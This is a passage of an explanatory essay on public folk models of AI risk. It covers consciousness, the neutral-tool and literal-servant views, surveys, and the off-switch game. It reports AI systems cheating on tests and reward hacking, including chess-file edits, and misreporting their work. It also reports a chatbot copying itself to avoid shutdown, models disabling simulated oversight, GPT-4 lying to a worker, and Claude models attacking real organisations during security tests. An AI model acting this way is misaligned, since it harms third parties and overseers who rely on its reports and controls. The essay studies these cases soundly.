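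The test is weak evidence of what a chatbot would do without such forceful instructions, because the researchers supplied the goal, the extreme wording and the means of escape. Quanta Magazine therefore concludes that an AI won't trick people to avoid being shut down unless someone tells it to. But people give AI systems goals all the time, and they can't foresee every step that would help achieve them. Systems can also learn aims that nobody gave them, as ChatGPT did when its training rewarded flattery.

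### Whether wanting needs a body

The same essay contains two better objections to Hinton. He told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that people don't work like that. Someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them. She thinks the picture of a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences comes from large corporations, an idea she takes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang.

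Mitchell's coffee example is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent agent will seek power. Bostrom makes a weaker claim, that many agents would have some reason to preserve themselves under a fairly wide range of conditions. People who fetch coffee also have many other goals, such as keeping their friends and staying out of prison, which limit what they will do for coffee. How far a given AI has similar limits depends on its training, so researchers have to test for them. The comparison with corporations also undermines the folk argument. A corporation has no feelings of its own, though its employees do, and Chiang complains that it can still pursue profit destructively.

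The second objection comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who works on the "enactive" approach to the mind. On this approach, caring begins with the struggle to stay alive. A cell must take in food from its surroundings while staying separate from them, or it falls apart, so things can be good or bad for it. A language model has nothing comparable at stake, because the words it produces don't affect whether it continues to exist. Di Paolo thinks an AI could care about its survival only if it had something like a body, with parts that depended on one another and could fail. Survival would then be its most basic concern, and couldn't be a subgoal derived from another goal. Such a machine might put off a task because it was overheating, or refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky.

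A system doesn't have to care about its survival to do things that keep it running, though Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to care. The chatbot, for example, copied itself without having a body. Mitchell herself told the magazine that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if they were only role-playing.

### Telling people that AI is not aware

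Communicators have already used AI's lack of awareness to calm people. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, recommends defining AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". According to the brief, people who had believed that AI thinks on its own and might one day take over were "seemingly reassured" by this definition and began to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control.

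This evidence comes mainly from conversations. In August 2023, the FrameWorks Institute held six two-hour online focus groups with six people each. In August 2024, it interviewed 50 people, who read texts that began with the same definition. The 36 focus group participants are too few to show how many Americans would find the definition calming, and some people may have agreed with it because the organisers had just presented it as fact.

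Before the focus groups, FrameWorks ran a pilot survey of 250 people recruited through Prolific. Participants defined AI in their own words and rated nine statements about it, such as "AI can develop a consciousness". After some unrelated questions, each read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. Across all five definitions, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. Only one definition mentioned awareness or consciousness. FrameWorks reports that its readers were the most likely to say their understanding had changed, but does not give the percentage.

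The pilot had no group that answered twice without reading a definition, so its results don't separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of answering the same questions twice. When someone reads that AI has no consciousness and then rates the statement that AI can develop it, the rating partly reflects their memory of what they read. The pilot also included no questions about takeover.

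The main survey experiments were much larger, with 7,867 American adults in three waves. FrameWorks dates them from July 2022 to March 2023, so the first wave began before the release of ChatGPT. These dates are puzzling because FrameWorks also says that the focus groups of August 2023 helped it choose the messages for the surveys. The survey questions covered bias, regulation and misconceptions, and none measured fear of a takeover.

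Some of the messages in the third wave combined the definition with an account of the people who choose the data, design the system and interpret its results. These messages reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% to 6%, compared with a group that read nothing. One of them stated that humans must interpret AI's results and put them to use. That was a fair description of many systems when FrameWorks wrote it, but it doesn't fit AI agents well, because they carry out multi-step plans themselves.

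### Correction or false reassurance

FrameWorks treats the calming effect as correcting an error. In its view, people who see AI as an intelligent being that threatens humanity overlook the human decisions behind it, and so miss what they could do about them. It is mainly concerned with harm that AI already does, for instance when police use arrest records from over-policed neighbourhoods to decide where to patrol. If people stop worrying about a machine uprising, they can pay attention to who chose the data. But FrameWorks warns that the definition may strengthen the belief that AI is objective, a belief it also found in its 2020 interviews.

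Part of this is a correction. If someone fears a takeover only because they think chatbots are already conscious and plotting, learning that most experts disagree gives them a good reason to be less afraid, since that belief is false or at least poorly supported.

But the participants also concluded that humans can control AI, and this doesn't follow from its lack of awareness. Whether people can keep control of very capable systems depends on what goals the systems acquire in training, whether anyone can detect bad goals, and whether the systems can get around attempts to correct them. Researchers who worry about loss of control mostly don't base their concern on consciousness. From their point of view, FrameWorks has replaced one mistaken inference with another that depends on the same premise, that danger requires consciousness. The participants used to think that AI was conscious and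 therefore dangerous, and now they think that it isn't conscious and is therefore under control.

A definition could avoid this by adding that a system without awareness can still pursue a goal in ways its developers didn't intend. FrameWorks did not test such a definition, so its research doesn't show whether people would remain calm after reading it, or whether they would still pay attention to bias.

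### Corion and the cool breeze

If people believed that only a conscious machine could be dangerous, a machine described as having feelings should frighten them more than one described as merely acting on its own. Pauketat and colleagues tested this in four experiments on autonomy and sentience, using an imaginary office assistant called Corion.

In one version, Corion is autonomous. When a cool breeze lowers the temperature of the room, it turns itself on, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead. In another, Corion is sentient, and it feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content long afterwards. Other participants read that Corion lacked these abilities. Everyone then rated, among other things, how much they agreed that AI in general might be harmful, for instance to future generations.

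The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience, with about 250 people in each. Describing an AI as sentient raised perceived harm about as much as describing it as autonomous, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

The third and fourth experiments varied both traits at once, so participants could read about a Corion that had feelings but couldn't act independently. Autonomy still raised perceived harm, while sentience made no reliable difference. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people in the second experiment had assumed a machine with feelings would also act on its own, and that this was what worried them. An exploratory analysis supports this explanation.

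These results count against the idea that people fear only conscious machines, but they fit the first premise of the folk argument quite well. The autonomous Corion had its own goals and changed them as it liked, which is what most people would call a will. Participants apparently found a will threatening with or without feelings. The effects were small, however. In the two larger experiments, autonomy explained only about 1% and 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm, although the descriptions greatly changed how autonomous participants thought Corion was. Reading about an autonomous Corion also had no effect on support for banning advanced AI.

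### How common the belief is

Few people give AI's lack of consciousness as their reason for dismissing the risk. Of the 1,101 people whom Rethink Priorities surveyed in 2023, 342 disagreed with the CAIS statement. The researchers sorted their explanations into themes, and one explanation could contain several. The most common theme, at 36%, was that other problems, such as climate change, mattered more, while 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet. Only 5%, or about 17 people, said that AI wasn't capable of such harm because it wasn't sentient, intelligent or autonomous enough. Some of them were talking about intelligence, so even fewer relied on consciousness. Slightly more, 8.8%, said that AI would remain under human control.

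These figures are a poor measure of how many people hold the belief. Participants wrote short answers in their own words, and people often leave out assumptions that seem obvious to them. Someone who wrote that AI was not yet a threat may have assumed that it would become one once it was conscious. The researchers also didn't categorize the answers of people who agreed with the statement, some of whom may have agreed because they expect AI to become conscious. Rethink Priorities adds that people may not know their real reasons, and that its sample was not representative of the American population.

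The focus groups suggest that people more often hold this belief as an unstated assumption than raise it as an objection. FrameWorks told participants only that AI had no awareness, and some concluded on their own that it wouldn't take over. None of these studies asked people whether an AI without consciousness could cause a catastrophe, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that few people offer the argument unprompted and an unknown number will accept it when told that AI has no awareness.

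### Who is anthropomorphising?

Researchers on both sides of the debate over AI risk accuse each other of treating machines as human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, thinks anthropomorphism hides the danger. In a 2008 passage that Bostrom quotes, Yudkowsky describes old science-fiction magazine covers that sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently treated her attractiveness as a fact about her that any creature would notice, even a giant insect.

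People can misjudge AI by assuming that any intelligent being would see cruelty as bad or paperclips as pointless. Bostrom argues that an AI could be much stranger than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, while an AI need not care about any of these. Someone who looks for human motives in a machine and finds no anger or ambition may wrongly decide that it is safe.

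The linguist Emily Bender attributes the fear of conscious, hostile machines to anthropomorphism. In a social media thread, she dismissed as "unscientific nonsense" the idea that machines which produce text are about to become conscious and turn on humanity. She added that such warnings work as advertising, since software that could take over the world must be impressive. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) explains why the idea is so tempting. To understand a sentence, people have to imagine what its author was trying to say, and they do this automatically even when the text has no author. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, to keep her conversation private.

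Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, extend the criticism to everyday descriptions of AI. They revive computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about "wishful mnemonics". McDermott wrote that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may fool many people, including himself, and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still thinks it understands. Bender and Inie object to phrases such as "the model creates realistic video" because they present the system as the actor and hide the people who built it and use it. They prefer to describe what people use a system to do. Their article isn't about AI takeover, but talk of an AI's "goals" is a clear example of the language they criticise. Other researchers have run experiments to test whether changing such words changes what readers believe.

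A story about GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, supports their complaint. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied about having a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone, gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, dealt with the worker on its behalf, and reminded it of its task when it lost track. Harari's version is close to the one OpenAI published, which also left out the researchers' prompts and help. Without the researchers, the story sounds like a machine's own scheme. Whether or not one calls it lying, GPT-4 did produce the false excuse, and the worker believed it.

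Bender goes further in *The AI Con*, written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Religion News Service reports that they accept that some signatories of public statements on AI risk are sincere, but think that others are running a con. This is a reason to check what companies claim about their products, but a company's commercial interest in a warning doesn't show that the warning is false.

### The intentional stance

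The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Bender calls it nonsense to think a chatbot will wake up and turn on its makers, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom don't predict that either. All three think people too readily imagine a human mind inside a machine. They disagree about whether it is also a mistake to say that a machine has a goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do: from its physics, from its design, or from the beliefs and desires it would make sense for it to have. He called the third the intentional stance, and people take it when they predict a chess program's moves from what it "wants". Dennett applied the stance even to a thermostat, which "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder. Taking the stance doesn't require believing that the thermostat feels the cold.

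In these terms, when Bostrom writes that an AI has a goal, he is predicting that it will find another route if someone blocks the first. Bender and Inie fear that readers will take the word as a claim about an inner life. Both can be right, because a word can be useful to specialists and mislead everyone else. Yudkowsky uses his monster to warn against a different error, taking the intentional stance and then assuming human desires. The stance predicts well only if one attributes the right goal to the system, and it would fail badly for someone who assumed that the sand counter wanted revenge.

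Describing AI systems as having goals is worth the risks only if it predicts their behaviour better than a plainer description does. Quanta Magazine describes chatbots as improvisers that produce whatever words are statistically likely, so one told to protect its mission at all costs will play that part. Both this view and Bostrom's predict that the chatbot in the renewable energy test would copy itself, so the result doesn't favour either. To distinguish between them, researchers could remove the forceful instructions and the hints about copying, and then change the obstacles. A goal would be the better explanation if the system kept finding new ways to the same result in situations that didn't resemble a familiar story, while improvisation would be the better explanation if small changes in the wording changed its behaviour.

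Responsibility can be addressed before those results are available. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that people and institutions choose an AI system's objectives and decide where to use it, which affects who is liable when something goes wrong. But training can produce behaviour that differs from the objective developers chose. In the ChatGPT incident, OpenAI rewarded the system for answers that users liked, and the system learned to flatter them. Including both facts identifies who is responsible and lets readers predict what the system will do next, without suggesting that it felt anything.

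## The belief that machines are objective and do exactly as told

Someone who decides that AI isn't conscious may think of it as a tool instead. Two folk models start from this view, and both assume that a machine does what people tell it to do. The neutral-tool model is reassuring, because in it AI is like a calculator and does harm only if someone gives it bad data or uses it for a bad purpose. The literal-servant model is frightening, because in it AI carries out orders so exactly that it can ruin whoever gave them.

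### Spoons, hammers and fortune tellers

Detailed evidence for the neutral-tool model comes from 25 two-hour interviews that the FrameWorks Institute held in October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. Interviewers asked about technology in general and then about two of three fields: policing, child welfare and health care. The institute was interested in predictive algorithms, programs that use past data to forecast things such as where crime is likely.

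Interviewees compared computers and phones to spoons and hammers, things that somebody made to be useful. They talked of data that people "fed" into AI and a result that it "spits out", but had little idea what happened in between. They reasoned that if the data were accurate, the result would be too. They also considered machines more accurate and less biased than people, whose emotions can "distort" reality. They therefore saw a lack of feeling as an advantage in detective work or diagnosis, but thought it made machines unfit to care for others. One participant found the idea of robots looking after children or patients as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".

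Interviewees thought of prediction as a kind of seeing. They thought AI would watch the present, mostly through cameras, and see the future like a fortune teller. One suggested implanting chips in children at risk of abuse so that social workers could watch over them around the clock. Hardly anyone mentioned Big Brother. AI predictions are estimates from past cases and can be wrong about anyone, so innocent people have a reason to fear them that they wouldn't have if AI could see the future. FrameWorks recommends comparing AI predictions to weather forecasts.

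When AI caused harm, interviewees blamed "glitches" or people with bad intentions. They wanted the government to monitor such "bad actors", including companies that might use AI unethically. But because they assumed that technology companies generally mean well, they trusted those companies to check their own products. They also suggested teaching users to behave responsibly.

The FrameWorks Institute generally reports only ways of thinking that appeared in a large majority of the interviews, so these are unlikely to be individual quirks. But only one of the 25 participants had no education beyond high school, and none had used ChatGPT. Millions of people have since seen a chatbot make an obvious mistake, which may have weakened their belief that machines are accurate. The belief that machines return the data put into them seems to have changed less. In the 2025 survey of how people think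 chatbots work, the most common answer was still that they look things up in a database.

### When everyone means well

Under the neutral-tool model, a machine can go wrong because of bad data, bad people or glitches. The version of ChatGPT that flattered its users involved none of these in the ordinary sense. The thumbs-up ratings accurately recorded what people liked, OpenAI wanted helpful answers, and the software ran normally. Someone looking for a culprit or a broken part will find neither, and may conclude that nothing went wrong.

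The remedies have the same limitation. Officials can check the data, train the users and punish anyone who abuses the system without ever examining what the system has learned to pursue. FrameWorks wants people to see that algorithms reflect the values and goals of their designers. This explains bias better than a glitch does, but it doesn't cover a system that learns an aim none of its designers had. There was little reason to cover such systems in the 2020 research, because a predictive algorithm typically produces a score for somebody else to act on.

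In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), attacked the neutral-tool model. He attributed to "the man in the street" the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does. Against this, he cited an IBM checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by studying past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the person who had programmed it. A respected computer scientist defended the neutral-tool model against Wiener.

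Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote that program, replied in the same journal four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or were derived from them by rules the programmer had specified. Newspapers repeated the reassurance. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 headline in which IBM's experts promise that electronic brains are no threat.

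Samuel was right that there is no magic, since everything in a modern AI system comes from data, design and training that people supply. But people can supply all of this without choosing or foreseeing what the system does. Samuel supplied everything his program needed to beat him, yet he couldn't have told it which moves to play. Today's developers specify even less, because they design a training process that produces the rules.

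### The broom that kept carrying water

Wiener drew his picture of the danger largely from old stories. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't remember how to stop it. Rushkoff's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1998) recalls the version in Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse chops up the broom with an axe and every splinter becomes another broom with a bucket. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

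The magic in these tales carries out requests literally, and Wiener expected machines to do the same. If the owner of a bottle factory programmed it for maximum output, unsold bottles might bankrupt him before he learned that he should have stopped production months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games might win on points even as the country was destroyed. He urged people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

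He also compared machines to the educated Greek slaves of ancient Rome, who must often have dominated their less intelligent masters. People want a slave to be both clever and obedient, he argued, but complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he blamed the danger on intellectual laziness. Some people, he said, were so "bamboozled" by the word "machine" that they didn't realise what machines could and could not do.

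The press soon mixed the obedient machine with the rebellious one. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, opens with both the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. These are very different warnings, since the apprentice's enchanted broom never disobeys anyone, whereas Frankenstein's creature turns on its maker because of how people have treated it.

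### What the paperclips were for

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the best-known modern version of the broom. In a 2003 essay he imagined a superintelligent machine whose highest goal was to make paperclips, and which therefore turned the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The example was meant as an illustration, not a prediction. It was meant to show that a very capable system could cause disaster by pursuing a trivial goal without limit, and that intelligence alone wouldn't lead the system to a better goal (the orthogonality thesis). Paperclips made a good example because hardly anyone has strong feelings about them.

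Many people remember the paperclip example as a story about a careless order, in which a factory owner asks for paperclips and gets too many. Yudkowsky, who also used the example early on, has said that he meant a case in which developers try to give a machine a sensible goal, but it ends up with an arbitrary one, such as making tiny shapes that happen to look like paperclips. That machine isn't following orders literally, since nobody asked it for paperclips.

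A common objection to the thought experiment is that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would surely know its owner didn't want that. This objection applies only to a machine that misunderstands its instructions, not to one that understands them and is pursuing something else. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI built to make people happy might know that its programmers never meant it to put electrodes in everyone's brain, but its goal would be whatever they had written into it, which might differ from what they meant.

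Such examples could plausibly spread the stereotype of the cold machine. The paperclip maximiser only calculates, and nobody can appeal to its feelings. Anyone who hears the story in one sentence, without the argument, may see it as another version of the Terminator and conclude that the machine is dangerous because it is cold. The story can also falsely reassure people. Someone whose chatbot understands vague requests may decide that researchers are worried about a stupid kind of machine that no longer exists.

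The stereotype, however, is much older than the paperclip story. Wiener took the literal servant from folk tales, and *Fortune* was printing the stereotype nearly four decades before Bostrom's essay. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes how writers of that decade, faced with machines that seemed to think, came to see feelings instead of intelligence as what made people human. None of the surveys described so far compared people who had heard the paperclip story with people who hadn't, which would be necessary to measure its influence. Researchers have probably borrowed the stereotype more than they have spread it, though the paperclip story does little to correct it.

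### Passing the test without doing the job

AI systems do sometimes behave like the broom, most clearly in reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes this as a problem that grows more important as AI agents become more capable and autonomous. Suppose developers want a model to write working software. They can't read every program it produces during training, so they write automatic tests and reward whatever passes. A program that does the job will pass, but so will one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If the model finds the second kind more easily, training will make it more likely to cheat that way again.

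Models also take such shortcuts after training. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. The literal-servant model explains this quite well, since the order was to win.

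The belief that machines do exactly as told can't explain a system that learns the wrong aim from the right reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a simple video game. They trained an AI player by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the player often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right had earned the same score during training, and the player had learned to go right.

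Language models are less likely to misunderstand what people want. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people constantly mean more than they say, so they can usually work out the point of a request. Later training rewards them for results. Understanding a request helps a model get good results, but if a shortcut scores just as well, the reward doesn't favour the answer the person wanted.

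Anthropic found clear examples in the training records of its own models. In one, the model concluded that the correct answer was 7 but answered 6, because it guessed that the answer key listed 6. In others, it acknowledged that a step broke the rules but took it anyway, because the tests would check only the finished files. An automated search found some form of this self-serving reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training.

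Explicit prohibitions help, but AI models don't always obey them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports on 22 models that attempted 23 computer-security puzzles under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, so the models evidently understood the rule. But eight still passed some puzzles by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning.

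Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also found that models can understand a rule and still break it. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time, unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of about 14% for GPT-5.4, one of the five models. Some models wrote in their reasoning that an action might be cheating, and then did it. When testers asked about it afterwards, models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than capability.

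Everyday complaints also suggest that literalness is only part of the problem. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. The largest category, at 43.4%, is "overeagerness", which presumably means doing more than the user asked. Nobody has verified these reports. Software sorted them into categories and rated nearly four in five as negligible or minor.

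### Four incidents during security tests

A set of incidents at Anthropic shows how well each folk model explains a real case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analysed how versions of its model Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of text in a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

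In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it before the library's defences removed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it identified the system as real. The fourth case, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

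Someone with the neutral-tool model would expect investigators to find a technical fault or a person to blame. There was a technical fault, and none of this would have happened without it. Anthropic first took a similar view. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. But the error explains only how the models reached the internet, not what they did there. One of them stopped when it recognised a real target and another carried on. AISI also reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers in that case had given it internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

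The literal-servant model predicts that Claude would keep looking for the secret text whatever got in the way, with no idea that the testers might object. The predicted persistence matches what happened. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and no AI model pursued anything except its exercise. But Mythos 5 did see the objection, and wrote early in its run that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026, which was the actual year.

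Anthropic's researchers tested how sincerely the model held this conclusion. They showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the history of the run, and those copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. The researchers also replayed the run with stronger hints that it was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now describes the main problems as biased reasoning and recklessness, which do not fit the belief that machines simply execute orders.

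Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, and almost never questioned that assumption. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no sign of the secret plan that someone who expects dangerous machines to be hostile would have looked for, and none of the models tried to hide its actions or work with other copies. But the models' explanations weren't reliable. Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. In July Anthropic had largely accepted what the models wrote about their own beliefs, which it now regards as a mistake. One of its automatic monitors made the same mistake, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

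Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, but thought one well-meant decision had probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible and was rewarded for accepting failure. Staff weren't sure that these exercises worked, and there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, further training with more of these exercises lowered the average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

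Nobody in this account wanted Claude to attack anyone. FrameWorks would point out that companies' incentives can cause systematic problems without bad actors, and a preference for the more convenient product is a plausible example. The account is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, so it matters that the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

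### How much models differ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, shows that different AI models behave differently on the same task. If they simply did as they were told, they would behave much alike. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test for reward hacking, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds the reward-hacking rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

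| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's models cheat at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company's good intentions can't be the whole explanation either. The lowest rates are encouraging because they show that the technology doesn't make cheating unavoidable. But a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would still cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs like these.

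A good score on these tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that a slightly earlier OpenAI model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated security tests more often than two of its predecessors. Someone choosing a model needs to know how it behaves on the work it will do, and they can't learn this from any general idea of what machines are like.

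### "We can always switch it off"

People who see AI as a tool naturally assume that they can always turn it off, since a tool like a hammer does nothing once its owner puts it down. Wiener noticed this connection in 1960, when the public took it for granted that people could interfere with a machine's operation at any time. Experts disagree about whether they can, and in Field's survey, academics were much more inclined than safety researchers to think that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

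The idea has considerable merit. AI runs on computers that people own and power. Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day it first saw that Claude might have reached the internet, and no model resisted. Developers can also automate the off switch, and Anthropic now uses monitors to halt a test when a model probes the limits of its environment.

But a switch is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about their position, so the patient can't stand up. People lack similar feedback when a machine acts faster than they can follow, and they may not know "until too late" when to turn it off. The earliest of the four incidents at Anthropic happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach by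 the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Switching a system off also doesn't undo what it has done. The harmful program was available for less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it in that time.

A more capable system might also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish a task if it isn't running. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, analyses this mathematically using a robot that wants what its owner wants but is unsure whether a plan will help. If the plan is worth U to the owner, acting at once has an average value of E[U], and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot proposes the plan and lets the owner decide, the owner will allow it when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative, so the average value is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never lower than E[U] or 0.

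Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4). Letting the owner decide is worth 6, because the owner prevents the bad outcome, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot is certain that its plan is good, and it weakens if the owner often makes poor decisions. It also depends on the robot wanting what the owner wants. A paperclip maximiser would gain nothing from the owner's judgment, because the owner would stop it for reasons unrelated to the number of paperclips.

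Whether people can always switch AI off therefore depends partly on what AI systems have learned to pursue, which the neutral-tool model leaves out. It is reasonable to assume that people can switch off today's systems when somebody is watching them closely. There is still reason to keep checking that assumption, because in laboratory tests models disabled simulated oversight after researchers had told them to reach a goal at all costs.

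## What the public fears about AI and how strongly

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires. No such records exist for AI systems escaping human control, so poll respondents have to judge that danger in some other way. In the 1970s, psychologists began studying how people make such judgments, partly because the public and engineers disagreed sharply about nuclear power.

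### Dread and the unknown

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were, whether people took them on by choice, and how many people they could kill at once. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) explains that two dimensions summed up most of these ratings. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people feel unable to control it, it could cause a catastrophe, and the people in danger aren't the ones who benefit. It scores high on "unknown" if it is new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to do its harm. Handguns scored high mainly for dread, microwave ovens mainly for being unknown, and nuclear power for both.

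Dread mattered more. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths per year. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. Lay people in this research thought nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but they were thinking of a year in which something went badly wrong.

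Feelings can also link judgments that ought to be separate. For *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave students information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Students who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, which the text hadn't mentioned. They seem to have based both answers on one general feeling about the technology.

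Folk models of AI can affect both dimensions of perceived risk, dread and unfamiliarity. Picturing AI as a cold machine that nobody can appeal to, or as a literal servant that nobody can stop, increases dread because people have no control over it. Picturing it as a neutral tool reduces dread because a person is always in control. The idea that AI will wake up one day makes the danger seem more unknown, since it would arrive later and without a visible sign. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a database will find it more familiar than it really is. A friendly chatbot may lower perceived risk by making people feel good. Pollsters rarely ask about dread or unfamiliarity directly, so their results are only a rough test of these ideas.

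### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who worked on the Royal Society's study of AI stories, group the hopes and fears in stories from the English-speaking West into four pairs. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear becoming more machine than human. They hope it will free them from work, but fear becoming unnecessary. They hope it will satisfy their desires, but fear that they will come to prefer machines to each other. And they hope AI weapons will protect them, but fear that the machines will turn on them.

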